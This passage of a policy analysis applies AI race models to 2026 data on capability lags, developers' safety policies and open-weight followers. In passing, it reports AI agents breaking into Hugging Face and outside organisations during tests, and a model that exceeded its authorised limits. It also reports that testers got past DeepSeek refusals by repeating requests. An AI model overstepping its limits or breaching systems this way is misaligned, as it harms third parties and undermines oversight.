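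AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models at developing exploits.

Open-weight developers are not the leader's nearest rivals, however. Epoch's May figures give these scores for the best publicly available model from each of five developers:

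| Developer | Model | ECI score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 |
| Moonshot (open-weight) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, only the first of these gaps would affect the leader's safety level. That gap is about a third as large as the gap to the best open-weight model.

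### Why months of lag are not a capability gap

A four-month lag can't be used directly as Δ in a race model because the units don't match. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a gap of 1 is the amount a developer gains by abandoning every precaution. Converting a lag into Δ therefore requires knowing how much time a developer could save that way.

If the saving is six months, as in Bostrom's example, a four-month lead is a gap of 0.67. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is also 0.67. The table repeats the calculation for other leads and savings.

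| Lead over nearest rival | Dropping all precautions saves 3 months | Saves 6 months | Saves 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 months | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 6 months | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

So the same four-month lead lets the leader take every precaution in one case and only a third of them in another. At best, the measured lags show which row applies, but not which column.

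A month of lag also represents more capability than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the frontier advanced by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so a four-month lag grew from about 2.7 points to 5. Edwards and Emberson found a larger average gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), or a little over six months of progress at the new pace. This is closer to their stricter estimate of the lag than to the headline figure.

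Other indexes show the same difference between lag in time and distance in score. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

A developer that can follow the leader closely may still be unable to overtake it. In the race models, a laggard that gives up enough safety can pass the leader. A real follower may owe part of its position to the leader's work, for example through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The Decoder's report suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest cyber tasks. A developer that depends on distillation could stay four months behind indefinitely and have almost no chance of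 finishing first, whatever precautions it dropped.

### How much a small lead decides

The leading model on Epoch AI's index has changed often since early 2024. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From that day until June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each and none for as long as 100 days.

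Many of these changes in the lead were by tiny margins. In the May figures, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025, OpenAI took the lead in December, Google took it back in February and OpenAI regained it in March. Each time, the margin was about one point or less, while the scores' confidence intervals span about ten points. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

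The record also measures leads by model rather than by developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months in a row.

Even with these corrections, a short lead has not shut rivals out, which is some evidence of low decisiveness. Prices are further evidence. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Customers who can wait a few months can get similar performance for less than half the price, which limits what a developer earns from being first.

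But most race models are about a final prize, such as control of the first system that can improve itself without help. Nobody has won such a prize yet, and leading an index for seven weeks is a different kind of success. A short lead might matter little until the last year of the race and then decide who wins. Different assumptions about a short lead give very different results. With Gan's settings, a seven-week lead over two level rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to only 36%, while under Armstrong and colleagues' rule the same lead makes victory certain.

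The turnover so far looks more like the perpetual race that Askell and colleagues describe than a contest with a finish line. But it does not show what developers believe about the finish line, and in the models those beliefs determine how much safety they give up.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

At least one leading developer takes its rivals' position into account in its safety rules. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

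In the new version, Anthropic makes its commitments to delay conditional on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research itself:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
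- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

A third commitment, to adopt a competitor's better safety measure when it is no more costly to do so, involves no promise to delay.

The first commitment closely resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the second is more like the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's. Anthropic does not promise to delay when competitors are close and their precautions are weak or unknown, which is the case that worries race modelers most. A significant lead may also be rare because the top place changes hands about every seven weeks, although a developer could have a private lead that no public index would show.

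Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It gives this as its reason, rather than a desire to win the prize. The same reasoning applies in Abraham and colleagues' model when a rival accelerates anyway. Anthropic says this situation had not arisen when it wrote the policy.

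Later versions soften the wording without changing the conditions. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and said this had always been true. In version 3.4, dated 8 July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments do not cover. The clause about a significant lead is the same as in February.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a different trigger. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. (Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may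 change.)

Under its clause, OpenAI can lower its requirements after a rival's careless release, even if the rival is behind, but not just because a careful rival has caught up. This is closer to the copying of unsafe moves in Han and colleagues' game than to the response to a narrow gap in Armstrong and colleagues' model. OpenAI must also stay safer than the rival, which limits how far it can copy. If two developers both followed such a rule, neither could use it to become less safe than the other.

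Written policies are only indirect evidence of what a developer does under pressure, but OpenAI faced such a choice in September 2026. On the 28th, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Competition was close at the time, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier.

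The decision counts against the simplest version of the closeness result, in which evenly matched rivals give up all their precautions. It fits several of the alternatives about equally well. OpenAI may have believed that a few months' delay would not decide the race, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' less decisive contests. It may have feared the danger enough for enmity to be low. Or it may have been protecting its business, as it would have reason to do even without a race, because customers have reason to avoid a system that exceeds its instructions. One decision is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have tested for longer, or shelved the model sooner, if its rivals had been a year behind.

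### Whether losers can cause harm

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR described in a report the following month. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Both cases happened during testing at rival companies, before anyone had won the race, though neither was anything like a disaster in the formal models' sense.

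Open-weight developers could also cause harm while trailing the leaders. AISI notes that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it cannot monitor users, withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. The safeguards AISI encountered were already weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on capability but far behind on safety.

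This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' extension, in which the loser's safety level also counts, much better than it fits the original assumption. It is weaker evidence that falling behind *makes* developers careless, because publishing a model's parameters rules out many precautions whatever the developer's place in the race. A fair comparison would look at developers that are behind but keep their parameters private, or at the same developer before and after it caught up.

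The harm in these examples is also mostly misuse, in which someone uses an AI model to attack others. In most formal models of the race, a disaster would hurt the developers themselves. A follower that expects its published AI model to harm strangers instead has less reason to be careful than those developers.

### What rivals can see of each other

Developers can see much more of what their competitors have released than of what they have built but not released. Epoch's index, the best public record of who is ahead, includes only released models with enough benchmark results. The typical lead on the index is less than two months, so if a developer withholds its best model for even that long, the developer at the top of the index may not actually be ahead.

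Anthropic says in its own policy that it expects in many cases to lack the information to tell which of its competitor-related scenarios applies, and that it will then have to use its best judgment. Both of its conditional promises to delay require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, so by default neither applies when Anthropic can't observe them. Better observation could bring the promises into force, but it could also reveal a close rival, which would release Anthropic from the first promise.

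The policy also provides for some disclosure in the other direction. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and includes internal models if they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Since July 2026, a report may describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before the next report appears, a competitor's latest information from these reports could therefore be seven months old, with sensitive details removed. In the illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could sustain mutual restraint with a delay of up to about a year at an effective hazard of 6%. Seven months is within that limit, but the illustration's figures are invented, and a risk report does not fully describe a company's capabilities.

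Companies have also promised to admit outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Fudenberg and Koh had proposed a nearly identical arrangement so that each firm would quickly learn if the other sped up. Evaluators who may report only to the host company, or only to a government, would not give competitors that knowledge, though they could improve safety in other ways. The effect on the race therefore depends on what evaluators may disclose, to whom and how soon.

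The pledges also cover only two of the companies near the front. They leave out Google and Meta, whose best models were within about four points of the leader in Epoch's May figures. A pacing agreement between two developers does little if a third can take the lead unobserved.

### The missing measurement

None of this evidence measures safety investment, the quantity the models are about. A direct test would need several years of records showing how much money, staff and computing power each developer devotes to safety, with safety defined the same way for all of them. That definition would be hard to agree on, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as either safety research or product development. A company that wanted to look careful could also relabel some of its staff as safety staff.

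The record would have to show safety's share of spending as well as the total, because a developer whose budget doubles can spend more on safety each year while shifting effort towards speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model gives a reason to look for that shift. The record should also include measures of time, such as the number of weeks between the end of training and release, and how many of them go to testing. A developer can cut testing time faster than it can dismiss a team, so testing time would probably change first when a rival got close.

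Even a perfect record would not be enough by itself, because past choices about safety help determine who leads, as in the experiments with people and language models. Researchers would also need changes in the gap that a developer did not cause, such as an unexpectedly strong release by a rival. Some of the 17 changes at the top of Epoch's index since February 2024 are candidates, but those in which a developer overtook its own model don't qualify, and many of the others were too small or too predictable to surprise anyone.

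Researchers could then compare each developer's testing time and safety share before and after the surprise. If closeness reduces safety, an overtaken leader should test its next model for less time. If Stafford and colleagues are right about adversarial rivals, a laggard that has just caught up should test for longer. If Tsoy is right about ordinary reliability, a strong open-weight release should lower closed developers' prices without changing their safety work, provided they stay in business. To interpret the results, researchers would also need to know what each developer believed at the time about the prize and the danger, because a company that saw no final prize to win would have no reason to react.

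## What the models imply when many open-weight developers follow closely

Suppose three closed developers are tied for the lead and ten open-weight developers follow about four months behind, roughly the lag that Epoch AI and AISI measured in 2026. No published model covers this case, so the results in this section are this report's own inferences from existing formulas, except where they are credited directly to a paper.

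The ten followers could narrow the gap between first and second place, add developers who might win, reduce the value of winning, leave the leaders with less money, or cause disasters themselves. Some of these effects raise the risk of disaster and others lower it.

### A nearer second place

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity. With enmity of 0.5, halving the gap from 0.3 to 0.15 halves the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%. If abandoning every precaution would save a developer about 13 months, these gaps correspond to leads of about four and two months.

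A follower has this effect only if it becomes the leader's closest rival. Suppose the closest rival is another closed developer eight months behind, which lets the leader be completely safe. If ten open-weight developers then appear four months behind the leader, its safety level falls to 0.6, just as it would if only one appeared. If the closest closed rival is instead two months behind, the leader's safety level is already 0.3, and the ten followers don't change it. This is nearer to the situation in 2026, when the leading closed developers were closer to one another than to the best open-weight developer. If three leaders are exactly level, they take no precautions in the model, even without followers.

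Extra followers matter if luck helps decide the winner. In the contest that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with decisiveness of 5 and enmity of 0.5, a leader 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.97 against one follower and 0.49 against ten. The risk of disaster rises from 9% to 54%.

### More contenders for the prize

At Gan's settings, each month of head start raises a developer's odds of beating a given rival by about 7.8%, so a four-month lead multiplies them by 1.35. A single developer with a four-month lead wins 40% of the time against two followers and 13% of the time against nine. If three tied leaders are four months ahead of ten followers, each leader wins just under 10% of the time, down from 33% without the followers, and the followers together win 71% of the time.

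Those chances look high for developers that are always behind, but the prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership, which a developer can win without arriving first, for instance if customers switch to a later model. However, the formula treats ten very similar followers as ten separate chances of beating the leaders, and followers that sell much the same thing will mostly take customers from one another. Counting them as a single contender gives each leader a 27% chance of winning.

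Having more followers weakens the incentive to speed up for a leader with a secure business, but strengthens it for one that has little besides the prize. One month of extra speed adds 1.8 percentage points to a single leader's chance of winning against two followers, but only 0.9 points against nine. The incentive depends on how this gain compares with the leader's expected stake, which is everything it would lose in a disaster, including the enterprise value it keeps even if a rival wins. At Gan's ratio, where the prize is worth three times the enterprise value, the extra month adds about 2.5% to that stake against two followers and 1.8% against nine. If the prize were nearly all the leader had, the month would add 4.5% against two and 6.5% against nine.

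The leader weighs this gain against the part of the danger that it takes into account. In Gan's baseline, developers divide a fixed total hazard, so a leader with nine followers counts only a tenth of that hazard. The hurdle for another month of delay then rises from 8.1% with two followers to 20.9% with nine. If adding followers does not change the leader's own hazard, the same increase in followers instead lowers the hurdle from 8.1% to 6.3%. The second assumption fits open-weight followers better, because a follower's training run does not make the leader's less dangerous.

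### A smaller prize

A follower with no hope of leading can still force prices down. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. According to Brookings, an American research institute, Chinese developers have much less computing power and capital than American ones, and focus on efficiency and cheap deployment. Such a developer may lower the reward for speed without competing to lead.

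Gan finds that a smaller prize lowers the risk of disaster. When the prize falls from 50% to 25% of the developers' combined stake, three racing developers cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 8.4%, and the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 48.7%. With three developers, this means the prize is equal to the enterprise value instead of three times as large. The reduction in risk is slightly larger than Gan finds from requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety.

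The gain depends on price competition shrinking the prize more than the rest of the business. A follower four months behind competes most directly with what the leaders sold four months ago, and may barely reduce the premium on their newest systems. Suppose it cuts each leader's enterprise value by two thirds without changing the prize. The prize's share then rises to 0.75. At that share, in Gan's results, the developers put 95% of their computing power into research and the probability of disaster is 81.4%. If the prize and the enterprise value shrink in proportion, the research share does not change. Cheap followers can therefore slow the leaders, speed them up or have no effect, depending on which revenue they take.

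A smaller prize can also offset a closer rival in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because it lowers enmity. If enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15, the leader's safety level stays at 0.6.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, followers that copy the leaders can make mutual restraint easier. Two leaders that race earn more as they advance, but copying followers advance with them, which reduces the leaders' gain, so the leaders give up less by slowing down. In the earlier illustration, firms could sustain pacing if the effective hazard was at least 5% a year, and racing stopped being an equilibrium above 15%. If copying followers reduced the growth in profit from each year of full-speed progress by 5 percentage points, those cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 12.5%.

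By contrast, Tsoy finds that competition among the firms that use AI models generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. But Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, so price competition may do nothing to prevent them.

### Less money for each leader

Lower prices also leave the leaders with less to spend. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this always delays AGI, but it makes the outcome more dangerous if the number of firms is below a critical level and less dangerous if it is above. The effect on danger therefore depends on whether the ten followers count as competitors in the race to AGI or only as cheap suppliers.

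In the small example used earlier, the critical number of developers is four. Cutting every developer's resources to a fifth raises the risk from 31.0% to 31.6% if only the three leaders are racing, and lowers it from 37.8% to 36.9% if all thirteen are. Both changes are small compared with the effects of a smaller prize or a closer rival.

The fragmentation result also has to be applied carefully here, because it concerns a fixed pool of resources divided among more firms. The ten followers bring their own chips and investors, so their arrival does not by itself divide the leaders' resources. It comes closer to doing so when customers move their spending to the followers.

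A leader in financial trouble might behave differently. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) called building AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. A developer that has to pay for that investment from shrinking margins might first cut the safety work that brings in no sales. The developers in Gan's model never run out of money, so the model cannot show how large this effect would be.

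### More sources of disaster

Followers add no danger of their own in two of the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, all the danger comes from the most advanced system. The result is very different in Gan's alternative case, where every developer adds its own hazard.

If three leaders together create a 75% probability of disaster, each leader alone would create a 37% probability. Ten followers, each with a tenth of a leader's hazard, add as much hazard as a fourth leader and raise the total probability to 84%. If each follower is as dangerous as a leader, the total is above 99%.

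Followers that are four months behind add less danger if a leader's safe arrival protects everyone from later systems. Gan counts hazard only until the takeoff period ends, reasoning that a highly capable AI still under control could help align its successors. When the leaders finish after 18 months, a follower four months behind has gone through only about 18% of the danger on its own path, because most of the danger comes at the end. Ten followers as dangerous as the leaders then raise the total to 89%. That is still a large increase, and the calculation assumes that the leaders can stop the followers from causing a disaster afterwards.

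Open-weight followers may also be dangerous at lower levels of capability. In July 2026, Anthropic published a statement by Amodei on open-weight models, which he called a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that more capable ones can carry a higher risk than closed models because, as AISI also noted, developers lose control of them after release. His main example was biology, where he fears that an attacker could quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon while a defence would take years. In that case, a follower's four-month lag hardly matters, because once it publishes a capable enough model, the danger remains however careful the leaders are.

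Other companies are more optimistic. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter in July urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models, Axios reported. Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed testing models before release to settle such questions.

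### The facts that decide the outcome

The table shows how differently ten followers could affect the same three leaders. Gan reports the research shares for the row without followers and for the two rows where only the prize or the enterprise value changes. The rows with contending followers come from applying the same reasoning to followers that stay four months behind.

| What the followers do | Hurdle for another month of delay | Leaders' research share |
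|---|---|---|
| No followers | 8.3% | 50% |
| Contend, leaving each leader's own hazard unchanged | 5.3% | A little above 11% |
| Contend, with all thirteen dividing the same total hazard | 23% | 95% |
| Reduce only the prize, by two thirds | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| Reduce only the enterprise value, by two thirds | 12.0% | 95% |

Whether the followers can win is disputed. Axios reported that American developers and policymakers feared China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. That fear assumes the followers could win. Anthropic says in its statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with these developers and campaigns for tighter controls on them. If Anthropic is right, a follower that relies on distillation can take customers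 from the leaders but cannot win the race.

That dependence also reduces what a leader gains by speeding up, but not what it loses by slowing down alone. With ten followers on fixed schedules, one extra month of speed adds about 1.5% to a leader's stake. If the followers copy whoever is in front, they arrive a month earlier too, so the leader gains only on the other two leaders and its stake rises by about 0.3%. A leader that slows down alone still loses about 1.5%, because the followers can copy the other two.

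Whether low-cost followers make the world safer overall depends on how much harm published weights can do. In Gan's more favorable case, a smaller prize lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to 48.7%. Ten followers would cancel that gain if each independently had about a 7% chance of causing a disaster. Total risk falls only if each follower's chance is below that figure, because the slower leaders then reduce risk by more than the followers add.

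### Delaying releases

Leaders could keep followers further behind by delaying the release of their models, since nobody can distil a model without access to it. If every follower depends on distillation, a two-month delay extends a four-month lead to six months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with the same enmity and conversion as before, a leader with no closer rival could then raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.9. Dangerous open-weight models would also appear two months later.

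The delay does much less for three leaders that are close together, because it leaves the gaps among them unchanged. In Gan's contest, it raises each leader's chance of winning against the other two and the ten followers only from 9.6% to 10.7%. Each leader can also keep developing at full speed while its newest model is hidden. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain the longer such progress stays hidden. Delayed release is therefore safer if outside evaluators can tell the other leaders what each has built.

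*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) suggests a rule that would let companies use an AI in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get new models before the companies used them for research, which would give society more time to respond. But if open-weight developers were not covered by the rule and were only four months behind the leaders, they could automate their research with models about five months ahead of those the leaders were allowed to use.

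### A common safety rule

A common rule can require precautions, limit speed or do both. Amodei proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. This addresses the danger from the followers' own models, though he acknowledges that it would have to be global to work. But like the safety requirements in Gan's model, it leaves the leaders' reasons to hurry largely in place.

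The AI Futures Project also proposes limits on speed. In one version, American companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. They would have to publish nearly all their safety research, partly so that no company could label capability research as safety research and keep the benefit to itself. Publication would also give followers better safety methods without their having to develop them, although it could not make followers use them.

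How much such a rule reduces the leaders' chances of winning the prize depends on whether the followers can progress without them. If a rule delays the three leaders by a year and the followers depend on them, the followers slow down too, and each leader's chance stays at 9.6%. If the followers continue at their own pace, they end up eight months ahead and each leader's chance falls to 4.7%. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, if the leaders paced at half speed, independent followers at full speed would close a four-month gap in eight months. With independent followers, the agreement would need to include thirteen developers instead of three.

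The AI Futures Project expects a domestic American rule to slow Chinese developers as well, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This assumes that American laboratories advance the frontier and Chinese ones copy it, which *America First*, a newsletter essay, calls a simplified view. In case they are wrong, the forecasters would set the permitted risk at a level that the United States could achieve alone, and relax that limit if China sped up.

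Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment in safety but lower profits, and that strict ones might drive a model provider out of the market. This risk is greater when cheap open-weight models have already reduced the provider's fees. A rule that binds only closed developers would add to their disadvantage.

### Fewer developers

Reducing the number of developers helps most when it removes a leader's closest rival or a dangerous model. Merging two open-weight followers does neither if both keep publishing models and a third follower is just as close. Merging two leaders leaves one fewer developer competing for the lead, and in Gan's baseline a race between two developers is much slower than one between three.

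A ban on using open-weight models could even be harmful. Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had considered action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using them, because legitimate businesses are not the most likely to misuse them. The ban would remove the followers' pressure on prices while leaving their models available to attackers. If that pressure had reduced the leaders' prize by two thirds, removing it would raise research by Gan's racing developers from 8.4% back to 50%. The leaders' own probability of disaster would rise from 48.7% to 75%, not counting any danger from the followers.

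Governments could also restrict what followers can build, rather than who may buy it. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claims that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a single leader could be completely safe at an enmity of 0.5 with even a 12-month lead. In Gan's contest, if three leaders are level with one another and 12 months ahead of the ten followers, each leader has a 14% chance of winning, which rises to 21% with a 24-month lead. The policy would mainly address the danger from followers, since the three leaders would still be racing one another, possibly for a larger prize.

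Adding a developer can also reduce the risk if the newcomer is careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments, and Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A public developer that released its weights after thorough testing could put pressure on the leaders' prices with less danger than a careless follower. It would still need to avoid releasing capabilities that no safeguard could contain.
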